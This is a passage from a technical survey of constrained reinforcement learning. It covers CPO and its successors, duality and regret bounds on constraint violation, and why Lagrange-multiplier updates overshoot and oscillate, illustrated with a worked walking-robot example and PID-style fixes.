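To compensate for these errors, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin called cost shaping. CPO constrains a larger cost, C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They used 5 steps for a simple point robot and 20 for the more complex ones. For example, a tipping robot with an estimated 30% chance of hitting the floor within that many steps incurs a cost of 0.3 before it falls. This gives the algorithm an earlier and smoother signal than the fall itself.

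The margin's reliability depends on the accuracy of the predictor, a small neural network trained on the robot's own experience. That experience must include unsafe states for the network to learn what leads to them. If the network assigns almost no risk to an unfamiliar posture, Δ is near zero and the robot has almost no margin in a situation where it may need one most.

### The 2017 experiments

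Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two types of simulated task. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a central strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and should avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which was used only in Circle. They ran each point-mass task with 5 random seeds and each of the others with 10.

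As a baseline, Achiam and colleagues used a primal-dual method with the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the comparison isolates how each method sets the weight on cost. They tried two learning rates for the multiplier and reported the better one.

CPO brought the average cost close to the limit in every task and held it there. The baseline usually met the limit by the end but over- or undercorrected along the way. Its clearest failure was in Ant-Circle, where it approximately satisfied the constraint until around iteration 350. The ant then learned to run, and cost spiked because the multiplier could not rise quickly enough. A policy that has met the constraint for hundreds of iterations can therefore still violate it when it learns a new skill.

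Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the baseline within the limit in the point tasks but could greatly reduce reward. In Point-Circle, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a limit of 5, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per iteration, so it would need at least 20,000 iterations to get from 1,000 to zero.

The curves show the shaped cost C⁺ in every task except Point-Gather, so they do not directly show the number of unsafe steps. In a separate ablation that measured the true cost C, cost shaping generally improved CPO's compliance and almost completely made up for its approximation errors. Without shaping, CPO was still close to the limit. The curves are also averages over seeds, so individual runs may exceed the limit while others stay below it, and an algorithm that steers the cost to exactly d leaves no margin for this variation.

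The amount of data would be a problem on hardware. The ant gathered 100,000 steps per update, in episodes of 500 steps. At 50 steps a second, 350 updates would take about 194 hours of motion. A bad policy would also run for 200 episodes before the next update, so if it exceeded the limit by an average of five unsafe steps per episode, it would take 1,000 unsafe steps beyond the limit in that time.

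These results, now of historical interest, showed that the method could work on small networks in a few simulations. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that the later Safety Gym benchmark exposed CPO's limits and prompted work in a different direction.

### Projection and first-order updates

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticize CPO's recovery step for making slow progress. Their method, PCPO, first takes a trust-region step based only on reward. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, as measured by either KL divergence or distance between parameters.

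If the old policy meets the limit, the KL version of PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. If the old policy exceeds the limit by an amount e, the bound replaces δ with δ + e²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b). For the robot that is 20 over the limit and can remove 4 per trust-region step, this is 26δ, so the worst-case error is about five times as large. PCPO can aim to return to the limit in one update because the projection may leave the original trust region, but its cost predictions are less reliable that far from the old policy. The proof also assumes that the set of policies within the limit is convex, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

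In four simulated tasks with five runs each, PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. All methods used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the 2017 value. The smaller δ reduces the largest correction one CPO recovery step can make by a factor of ten, but PCPO's projection can go further, so the setting may have favored PCPO. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, interpreted the same results as showing that PCPO had no consistent advantage over CPO.

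Their own method, FOCOPS, avoids CPO's matrix calculations. Belouadah and colleagues note that simpler methods of this first-order kind, which need only gradients, can match or outperform second-order ones. FOCOPS begins by solving CPO's update as if the policy could assign any probabilities at all, without the restrictions of a neural network. The solution has the form:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ]

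In this formula ν, not λ, is the cost multiplier, and λ controls how sharply the policy shifts toward better actions. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π*. If the old policy meets the cost limit, CPO's worst-case bound applies to π*. But the robot runs the network, and the bound does not cover the difference between the network and π*.

The practical version departs further from the theory by fixing λ in advance and adjusting ν after each batch as a Lagrangian method would. The weight on cost can therefore again lag behind a sudden change in behavior.

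Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots under speed limits, with 10 seeds each. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six. Its average final cost exceeded the limit on two, by 0.2% for HalfCheetah and 3% for Swimmer, while CPO's was under the limit on all six. The bound assumes that the policy being updated is safe, but Swimmer's initial policy was not, and FOCOPS took several iterations to bring it near the limit.

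## What convergence and regret proofs say about violations along the way

CPO's bound applies to each update separately. The theory of Lagrangian methods mostly concerns the result of a long sequence of updates, and much of it does not bound how many policies exceed the cost limit along the way.

### Zero duality gap

The dual function gives the best score that a Lagrangian method could reach at each price λ:

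D(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

D(λ) is at least the reward of the best policy within the limit, because such a policy incurs no net penalty. The minimum of D over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore the tightest upper bound of this kind, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best permitted reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

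Suppose the walking robot has a fast gait, with a reward of 100 and 50 unsafe steps per episode, and a slow gait, with a reward of 50 and no unsafe steps. The limit is 25 unsafe steps. D(λ) is the larger of 100 − 25λ and 50 + 25λ, which is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 75. The best permitted policy also has a reward of 75, which it gets by using each gait half the time. The proof uses the same kind of mixing. For any two policies, there is a single policy whose state and action frequencies are the average of theirs, so its reward and cost are also the average of theirs.

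Knowing the right λ is not enough to identify the right policy. At λ = 1, the fast gait, the slow gait and every mixture of them all score 75. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that the theorem above makes constrained learning seem no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the search for λ. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) warns against treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed λ, an error known as the scalarization fallacy.

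The best policy is the fast gait when λ is below 1 and the slow gait when λ is above 1. Suppose λ starts at 0.9 with a step size of 0.01. The robot learns the fast gait and exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises to 1.15. It then learns the slow gait, and λ falls back to 0.9. This cycle repeats forever, with the expected cost alternating between 50 and 0. With a step size of 0.001, λ can alternate between 0.99 and 1.015, much closer to its optimal value of 1, but the expected cost alternates just as widely.

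Paternain and colleagues also proved that this procedure, called dual descent, converges. Their theorem bounds D(λ), not the violation of each policy. In the last example, D(λ) is always within 0.4 of its optimum, although every second policy exceeds the limit by 25. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for every λ it encounters. In some problems, the limit has to hold for a whole range of transition probabilities, for example when an engineer does not know the floor's friction. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example of such a problem in which the duality gap is not zero.

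### Why a slow multiplier allows many violations

Learning a nearly optimal policy for each λ takes too much computation, so practical algorithms adjust the policy and λ together. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves convergence for a scheme in which the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest. The ratio of λ's step size to the policy's must shrink to zero. For example, if the step sizes at update k are 1/k for λ and k^−0.6 for the policy, the ratio is about 6% at update 1,000 and 0.4% at update one million. The policy can then nearly settle before λ changes much, so the proof can treat λ as a constant.

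The same slowness prolongs violations at the start. If λ begins at zero, the policy learns to ignore cost, and λ rises only while policies exceed the limit. Suppose the two-gait robot uses the fast gait until λ reaches 1. With a step size of 0.01/k, the kth update raises λ by 0.25/k, and the robot runs 31 violating policies before it switches. With 0.001/k, it runs more than 10¹⁷. Both schedules satisfy the theorem's condition on step sizes, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Ding and colleagues object to asymptotic results in general because convergence can be arbitrarily slow, with oscillation and overshoot in any finite time.

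Even the final policy is guaranteed to meet the limit only if every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. Otherwise, training could get stuck at a policy that violates it. Tessler and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. Three finished slightly above the limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%.

### Weak and strong regret

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over all episodes compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraints. Theorists bound it together with the total constraint violation. Both totals have a weak and a strong version. The weak version is a signed sum, so for violation, safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. The strong version of violation is the cumulative excess cost, which doesn't allow this cancellation.

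Suppose the robot whose expected cost alternates between 0 and 50 runs 1,000 policies for one episode each. Its average cost is 25, which meets the limit, so its weak violation is zero. Its strong violation is 500 × 25 = 12,500, because half of the policies exceed the limit by 25. The weak reward regret is also zero, because the fast gait earns 25 more than the best permitted policy and the slow gait earns 25 less.

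A useful regret bound is sublinear, meaning the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average per episode tends to zero. The 2020 paper *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* proved weak bounds of order √T for a standard primal-dual algorithm. A robot that alternates forever satisfies such a bound. The paper also gave a method with strong bounds of order √T, but it relies on linear programming. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) describes linear programming as highly inefficient in practice.

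### The average policy and the last one

Weak bounds give a guarantee for the average, or mixture, policy. To run it, the robot stores every policy from training and draws one at random before each episode. In the alternating example it would draw the fast gait half the time, so the mixture's expected cost is 25, although no stored policy has that cost. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory and that any one of them may violate the constraint badly. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because parameters halfway between two gaits may not produce a working gait.

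The mixture does not help during training, because the robot gathers data with one policy after another, and each has its own expected cost. A last-iterate guarantee is more relevant because it applies to individual policies. Under this guarantee, the current policy's reward approaches the optimum and its violation approaches zero as training continues, but there can still be a long run of violations first.

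### Damping the cycle

The regularized method of Ding and colleagues adds two terms. The policy earns a bonus of τ times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions, and λ decays slightly at each update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is the step size. The full method also caps λ. In the two-gait example, suppose the bonus applies only to the choice of gait and τ = 5. The best response to λ = 0.9 is then to use the fast gait 73% of the time, and at λ = 1.1 it is 27%. The cost now changes gradually with λ, and with a step size of 0.01 the cycle dies out.

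The cycle dies out, but λ stops moving when J_C − d = τλ, so the robot settles at about 29.8 unsafe steps, still over the limit. At τ = 0.5 it settles at about 25.5, but the best policy for a given λ then changes so sharply with λ that the cycle returns unless the step size is below about 0.0016. A smaller violation therefore requires weaker regularization and smaller steps. To bring both the reward shortfall and the violation below a tolerance ε, Ding and colleagues set τ proportional to ε² and η to ε⁴. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many. The guarantee covers every policy after that many updates. Tightening the limit slightly in advance can remove the remaining violation, but again only late in training.

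The second method is called "optimistic" because it uses a prediction. Each round takes a trial step with the previous gradients, then goes back and takes the real step with the gradients at the trial point. Those gradients reflect where the policy and λ are heading, which damps the cycle without a lasting bias. The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per round, but that factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The proof requires a unique optimal pattern of state visits and a positive probability of starting in every state, a condition that fails for a robot that always starts from a standing position.

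In October 2026, Lu and colleagues removed this starting-state assumption and handled several constraints at once. In their analysis, if λ changes slowly enough, one policy update per change keeps the policy close to the best one for the current λ. This gives a rate of about 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 if training starts with a policy already close to the best one for the initial λ. Under the second rate, halving the tolerance takes about 11 times as many updates. Solving for the policy almost exactly at each λ improves the rate to 1/ε² but requires an inner training loop.

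The faster rates do not make training safer. At the end, the algorithm retrains the initial policy with λ fixed at its final value, and the theorem covers only this retrained policy. λ also starts at zero, and the 1/ε⁵ rate requires a step size proportional to ε⁴. If the step size were 0.0001 in the two-gait example, the robot would run roughly 400 violating policies before λ came near 1.

### How fast strong violation grows

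The main theorems for the methods in the previous section assume exact values, but a robot in an unfamiliar environment has to explore to estimate them. Müller and colleagues combined the regularized updates with exploration and obtained the first sublinear strong bounds for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, of order T^0.93 for both reward and violation. Their algorithm counts how often the robot has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus to the estimates for rarely tried actions. The bonus applies to safety as well as reward, so the algorithm treats an action as safer than the data warrant until the robot has tried it often enough.

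If total violation is bounded by T^0.93, the average violation per episode is bounded by T^−0.07, which halves only when T grows by a factor of about 20,000. The bound still ensures that the share of episodes exceeding the limit by any fixed amount goes to zero, which no weak bound can do. In a simulated problem with five states and five actions, the unregularized algorithm kept oscillating while the regularized one settled. Changing the learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller. The regularized algorithm needed hand-tuned settings to show its advantage quickly, because the settings from the theorem were too cautious.

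Stradi and colleagues reduced the strong bounds to order √T by using a multiplier that takes only two values. It is zero when the optimistic estimate of cost is within the limit, and (N + 1)/ρ otherwise, where N is the episode length and ρ is the widest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the safest policy takes no unsafe steps, ρ is 25 and the higher value is about 40, which is high enough that no policy can gain from a violation. The user has to know ρ in advance, and the guarantee does not cover the last policy.

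*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines regularization with a safety margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6) over episodes t. At this rate, the margin shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover, so total strong violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, while reward regret grows like T^(5/6).

| Method | Strong violation after T episodes | Growth in T that halves the average |
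|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | order T^0.93 | about 20,000-fold |
| Stradi and colleagues | order √T | 4-fold |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | 2-fold |

These rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the constant in the last row is large. The proof allows an initial phase in which every episode may violate the limit by up to the episode's length. The length of this phase scales with N⁹, multiplied by other factors that depend on the size of the problem. For five-step episodes, N⁹ is nearly two million. Zuo and colleagues observed violations near zero in experiments with 20 states, five actions and five steps, but they had divided the theoretical margin by 100,000 because it was too conservative. The experiments therefore support the algorithm's design more than the size of the bound.

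### Starting from a known safe policy

Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm needs some prior information to explore an unknown CMDP without violations, since it cannot otherwise know that an action is unsafe before trying it. A known safe policy provides such information. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner given a strictly safe policy can have zero constraint violation, with probability as close to 1 as the user likes, while its reward regret grows only like √T.

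The margin below the limit leaves room for exploration. Suppose the known policy averages 5 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, against a limit of 25. If the robot runs an untested policy in a random 2% of episodes, the overall expected cost is at most 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9, even if the untested policy is unsafe at every step. "Zero violation" in these theorems refers to expected cost, so the constraint holds even though the robot may be unsafe throughout about one episode in fifty.

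Liu and colleagues can keep total violation bounded when a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown. Zuo and colleagues classify this as a weak guarantee. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a strong guarantee, but its algorithm needs a known strictly safe policy and must solve a computationally demanding optimization problem in every episode. The paper describes the algorithm as provably safe while exploring, but its sublinear bound still permits violations.

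Standing still may be a strictly safe policy for a four-legged robot that must avoid falling. But if a robot cannot balance without a trained controller, or if its cost includes failing to leave a hazardous area, someone has to build the safe policy first.

### From finite tables to neural networks

Most of these results assume a finite set of states, and the regret bounds depend on the number of states. If the walking robot has 12 joints and a program rounds each angle to one of ten values, there are 10¹² combinations before counting speeds or body tilt. At 50 steps a second, visiting each one once would take more than 600 years, so the exploration bonuses would stay large almost everywhere.

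Extensions to large state spaces replace the table with a fixed list of features. In a log-linear policy, each action's score is a weighted sum of features, and training changes only the weights. Ding and colleagues need an approximation error of order ε⁸, and Lu and colleagues need one of order ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, leaving out constants. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) makes the number of episodes depend on the complexity of the features instead of the number of states. For finite tables, it also reduces the dependence on the tolerance from 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶ episodes. The proof requires that, at every update, the critic is accurate overall and not too pessimistic in any state. Nobody can check this for a neural critic on a robot, and a neural policy's features also change as it learns.

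The duality theorem carries over more easily, at least in theory. Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate every policy, with an error that grows like 1/(1 − γ). They concede that common networks cannot do this, because such networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot facing an obstacle might do best by going left half the time and right the other half, but a normal distribution centered between the two would most often send it straight ahead.

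PPO-Lagrangian in its basic form also has no decay term on λ and no schedule that slows λ relative to the policy, so neither Ding's nor Tessler's theorem applies to it, and the proofs can't be used to calculate how many violations it will produce. They do help explain where violations come from. The two-gait robot alternates between safe and unsafe policies even though it has exact costs and finds the best policy at every λ, so a more accurate critic or a larger batch would not, by itself, stop a neural network from doing the same. A larger network would also not remove the need for prior information about which actions are unsafe.

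## Why the multiplier overshoots and oscillates

PPO-Lagrangian changes the policy only slightly between updates of λ, so its cost moves in slow waves instead of jumping back and forth like the two-gait robot's. As long as λ stays above zero, its value after k updates is:

λₖ = λ₀ + K Σᵢ (J_C(πᵢ) − d)

λ is therefore a running sum of past excess cost, multiplied by the gain K. Control engineers call such a rule an integral controller. The sum grows for as long as cost is above the limit, so λ is still rising when cost peaks and reaches its own peak only when cost has come back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, and it pushes cost well below the limit.

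Stooke and colleagues recorded this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, where λ trailed cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout training. They regard this lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes the same cycle outside reinforcement learning, in which a multiplier has no effect when it is too small and enforces the constraint beyond the required level when it falls too slowly.

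### One cycle in numbers

Suppose the walking robot's expected cost changes by η(1 − λ) per iteration. Learning to earn reward raises the cost, the penalty lowers it, and the two effects balance at λ = 1. Let η = 1, K = 0.0025 and the limit be 25 unsafe steps per episode, with cost and λ both starting at zero.

For the first 25 iterations, cost is below the limit, so λ stays at zero and cost rises by 1 per iteration. The robot crosses the limit with no penalty. λ takes another 31 iterations to reach 1, and cost climbs to about 45 in the meantime.

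| Iteration | Expected cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 56 | 45 | 1 |
| 88 | 25 | 2 |
| 119 | 5 | 1 |
| 151 | 25 | 0 |

The cycle then repeats about every 126 iterations. In each cycle, about 63 consecutive policies exceed the limit, by a total of about 800 unsafe steps if each policy runs for one episode. With ten episodes per iteration, the total is about 8,000.

These 800 units also raise λ from 0 to 2, since 800 × 0.0025 = 2. To bring λ back to zero, the robot must accumulate 800 units below the limit, so the signed violation sums to zero over a full cycle.

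### Where damping comes from

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that the updates of a parameter and its multiplier combine into the equation of a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues brought the result into constrained reinforcement learning. The derivation treats training as continuous in time. Let x be a single policy parameter, f(x) the negative of the reward and g(x) the excess cost, J_C − d. With dots for rates of change and primes for slopes, the two updates are:

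ẋ = −f′(x) − λg′(x)

λ̇ = αg(x)

where α is the gain on λ. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives:

ẍ = −f″ẋ − λg″ẋ − λ̇g′

Replacing λ̇ with αg and collecting terms gives:

ẍ + (f″ + λg″)ẋ + αg·g′ = 0

The last term pulls the policy toward the limit, like a spring. The middle term, like friction, provides the only damping. Its coefficient, f″ + λg″, is positive if reward gains shrink as the policy changes further, or if cost rises more and more steeply. With many parameters, this coefficient becomes a matrix of curvatures, and Platt and Barr prove convergence when that matrix is positive definite, which means it damps motion in every direction.

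The proof adds the kinetic energy to the energy stored in the spring. The total, ẋ²/2 + αg²/2, changes at the rate −(f″ + λg″)ẋ². In the walking example, reward and cost are both linear, so f″ and g″ are zero and the total energy stays constant. The equation reduces to C̈ = −ηK(C − 25), where C is the expected cost. C oscillates with a period of 2π/√(ηK), or 126 iterations. If λ = 0 when C crosses the limit, C overshoots by √(η/K), or 20.

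A little curvature damps the oscillation substantially. If the upward push on cost weakens by 0.02 for each unsafe step above the limit, the first peak is about 40 instead of 45, and the second is about 29. In Platt and Barr's tests, their method converged for a route-planning problem with a quadratic objective, but it oscillated without damping when they used it to recover a code from a noisy signal, where the objective was linear. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) also warns that relaxing strict convexity can lead to oscillation.

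A low enough gain removes the oscillation, but the smoother cost curve can come with far more total violation. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) gives a condition for oscillation that becomes K > ηa²/4 in the walking example, where a is the curvature. With a = 0.02, the cycle disappears once K falls to 0.0001. But cost then peaks at about 62, and the total excess is 10,000, compared with about 850 at K = 0.0025. The excess is so large because λ still has to climb from 0 to 1, which takes a net excess of 1/K whatever the curvature.

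Baelde found that three widely used implementations of PPO-Lagrangian by default set the multiplier's step size to 117 to 167 times the policy's. These ratios overstate the difference, because the policy takes many gradient steps for each multiplier step. Even so, the defaults conflict with the convergence proofs that require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Whether a robot's training oscillates also depends on curvature, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network.

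In the undamped example, quadrupling the gain K halves both the overshoot and the period. Stooke and colleagues also saw smaller and shorter cost oscillations as they raised the gain. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle, because in the linear analysis a larger gain reduces the damping per cycle. The two findings are compatible under the spring equation, because a larger gain makes the swings that follow a crossing at λ = 0 smaller, but the motion takes more of them to die out.

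### How delay feeds the swings

So far λ has responded to the current policy's cost. Suppose the measurement is τ iterations old, for instance because the algorithm averages over recent episodes. For a short delay, the old cost is roughly C − τĊ, and substituting this into the undamped equation gives:

C̈ − ηKτĊ + ηK(C − 25) = 0

The middle term now has a minus sign, so it adds energy instead of removing it. The old measurement is too low while cost is rising, so λ grows too slowly, and too high while cost is falling, so λ stays high for too long.

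Each cycle multiplies the size of the swings by about e^(πτ√(ηK)), which is 2.2 for a delay of five iterations. If a robot started one unsafe step over the limit, with λ at its correct value of 1, the swings would exceed 20 unsafe steps after four cycles, or about 500 iterations. Curvature can offset shorter delays, but with a = 0.02, a delay of about eight iterations cancels all the damping.

The order of the two updates also matters. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, note that practitioners often prefer to alternate, updating λ first and then using the new value to update the policy. In the walking example, this order keeps the swings at a constant size. Using the old λ instead is equivalent to a delay of one iteration, and the swings grow by about 17% per cycle. Stooke and colleagues update λ before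 the policy. The pseudocode of Belouadah and colleagues updates it afterward, though their method also adds an immediate correction for violations.

The floor at λ = 0 eventually stops the swings from growing. Once λ reaches zero, it stays there until the measured cost exceeds the limit again, while cost rises by 1 per iteration. Every later cycle therefore starts from the same state, however large the previous swing was. With a delay of five iterations, λ starts to rise when cost is already 30, cost peaks at about 49, and each cycle adds about 990 units of excess instead of 800. The formula would give negative costs on the way down, which is impossible for a count of unsafe steps, but this does not affect the next peak. Baelde found the same kind of bounded cycle in simulations of a linear model.

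Baelde also measured the effect of delay in a small agent trained with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. The multiplier used the average cost of the last ten steps, which is 4.5 steps old on average. Averaging lowered the damping ratio (oscillation stops at 1) from 0.063 to 0.034. The short-delay formula predicts 0.035. This agreement supports the formula, but each episode had only one decision, so the result doesn't show how large the delay is on a walking robot.

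### What sets off an overshoot

According to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, implementations typically start λ at zero. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on problems with several constraints, reports that training can be sensitive to this choice. When λ starts at zero, an untrained robot that already exceeds its limit receives no penalty at first. Starting λ at the right value helps such a robot, but it does not help one that starts below the limit. If the walking robot starts with zero cost and λ = 1, λ falls to zero within about 19 iterations because cost is below the limit. Cost then rises past the limit with no penalty and peaks at 45, the same peak as before.

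Learning a new skill can cause another overshoot long after the first has died out. Stooke and colleagues point out that the upward pressure on cost changes as the agent learns to earn more reward. Suppose the robot has settled at a cost of 25 with λ = 1 and then discovers how to run, which raises the required λ to 3. Cost climbs to about 65 and stays above the limit for about 63 iterations, accumulating 1,600 units of excess, twice as much as in the first overshoot. This is probably why the ant's cost spiked under the primal-dual baseline in the 2017 CPO experiments.

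The scale of the reward also matters, although it doesn't change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the required λ by 10. In the walking example, with policy steps of the same size, cost would then change by 1 − λ/10 per iteration. Cost would peak at about 88 and stay above the limit for about 199 iterations, for a total excess of 8,000 units. Stooke and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task and found that multiplying rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the controller's gains by 10. They add that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within a single run, so a gain that suits early training may be too low later.

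### A multiplier that switches between two values

An obvious way to avoid the slow running sum is to solve for λ exactly after each batch. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why this produces a different kind of instability. With the policy held fixed at an expected cost c, the best λ between 0 and some maximum λ_max is the one that minimizes λ(d − c). This expression is a straight line in λ, so the minimum is at one end:

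- λ = 0 if c is below d
- λ = λ_max if c is above d
- any value in between if c equals d

The penalty therefore jumps from zero at a cost of 24.9 to its maximum at a cost of 25.1. This jump occurs even when the cost estimate is exact, whereas the oscillations in the walking example come from the interaction between λ and a changing policy. An entropy bonus in the policy's objective does not remove the jump, because the bonus is constant while the policy is fixed. A quadratic penalty on λ makes the response continuous, but λ stays at zero until a violation occurs, so it lags behind the policy if cost estimates are late.

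Switching does not necessarily cause many violations. If λ in the walking example jumps between 0 and 10 with a delay of five iterations, cost peaks at 31 and the excess is only 21 units per cycle. The robot loses reward instead, because the penalty drives its cost to zero and it has to relearn its gait about every 37 iterations. The example favors switching, though, because it assumes that cost falls in proportion to λ. With λ = 10 and the usual division by 1 + λ, about 91% of the weight in the policy's objective moves from reward to cost in one update, and a neural network may not respond so smoothly.

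### Noise, nonlinearity and partly trained policies

The spring equation leaves out sampling noise. If each batch's estimate of the expected cost is off by about 5 unsafe steps, independently of the others, the errors shift λ by about 0.1 over 63 iterations at K = 0.0025. That is too small to explain swings from 0 to 2, but noise of this size can keep restarting them when damping is weak. In Baelde's linear analysis, noise of constant size widens the fluctuations but does not determine whether a swing grows or dies out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, treat noise and the drifting policy as a single disturbance that an integral controller always lags behind. Their method estimates this disturbance and subtracts it.

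Real cost functions are also curved, so no single value of η suits them everywhere. Belouadah and colleagues emphasize how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. A correction of normal size overshoots where cost changes steeply and brings the robot back too slowly where it is flat. Cost may change steeply when a robot is near its balance point, since a slightly longer stride can turn a stable gait into a fall. The problem may be worse when a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an overshoot in one state then spreads to similar states.

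Baelde's experiments give some idea of when the linear theory is reliable. In one set of runs, the effect of the agent's action on cost rose and fell periodically by 40%. The critic had averaged over many of these cycles, while the multiplier responded to each one. At one frequency, the theory predicted a large oscillation in λ if the multiplier's effective gain was 100 times the policy's, and none if it was 10 times. All ten runs oscillated at the higher ratio, and none of the ten did at the lower. At three other frequencies, the theory predicted that oscillations would die out, but 18 of 30 runs oscillated because λ kept hitting its floor at zero, which the theory ignores. Average cost stayed within the limit in all of these runs, but this is a signed average, so costs below the limit can offset violations.

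The agent also used plain gradient descent. Baelde did not test adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step according to recent gradients and so change η during training.

The worked example also assumes that the policy responds to λ at a constant rate. Stooke and colleagues note that in practice each iteration only partly optimizes the policy, so λ can drift from its ideal value even if it starts there. How much a policy changes per iteration depends on the number of gradient steps, on PPO's clipping and on how much the robot has already learned. Such calculations can explain the shape of a cost curve and how it changes with K. But to predict the number of falls in a particular training run, engineers would need values of η, a and τ that they can estimate only by running the robot.

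## Controlled experiments on rules for updating the multiplier

An engineer who cannot predict how a policy will respond to λ can still damp the swings by changing the rule that sets λ. Stooke and colleagues replaced the running sum with a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm computes:

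λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev))

I is the running sum of J_C − d, kept at or above zero, and J_C,prev is an earlier cost measurement. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian update.

### What each term does

The proportional term depends only on the current excess. With K_P = 0.1, it adds 1 to λ when the robot is 10 unsafe steps over the limit and nothing when the robot is back at the limit. In the walking example from the previous section, it adds friction to the spring equation:

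C̈ + ηK_P·Ċ + ηK_I(C − 25) = 0

This friction does not depend on the curvature of reward or cost. With η = 1 and K_I = 0.0025 as before, K_P = 0.1 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

| | Integral term only | With K_P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost above the limit | 20 | about 7 |
| Highest λ | 2 | about 1.1 |
| Total excess | 800 in every cycle | 400 in all |

The remaining 400 units are the net excess, 1/K_I, that must accumulate in the running sum to bring λ to 1. Removing the integral term would be worse, because the proportional term alone reaches 1 only when the robot's cost is 10 over the limit, so cost would stay at 35 permanently.

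The proportional term also passes sampling noise directly to λ. If a batch overestimates cost by 5 unsafe steps, the proportional term raises λ by 0.5, while the integral term raises it by about 0.01. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the signal with a moving average that keeps 95% of its previous value at each iteration. The data in this average are about 19 iterations old on average, which brings back some of the delay that contributes to oscillations. In the walking example, the smoothed term would still be negative more than ten iterations after the robot crossed the limit. The delay mattered less in their experiments, where training could last about 3,000 iterations.

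The derivative term responds to rising cost, so it can act before the robot reaches the limit. With K_D = 0.5 and no proportional term, cost in the walking example would approach the limit at about 0.67 per iteration instead of 1. The derivative term is zero when cost falls, so it doesn't slow the robot's return to safety. But the proportional term is negative below the limit and can cancel the derivative term. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.5, λ stays at zero until cost is within about 5 of the limit.

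### The 2020 experiments

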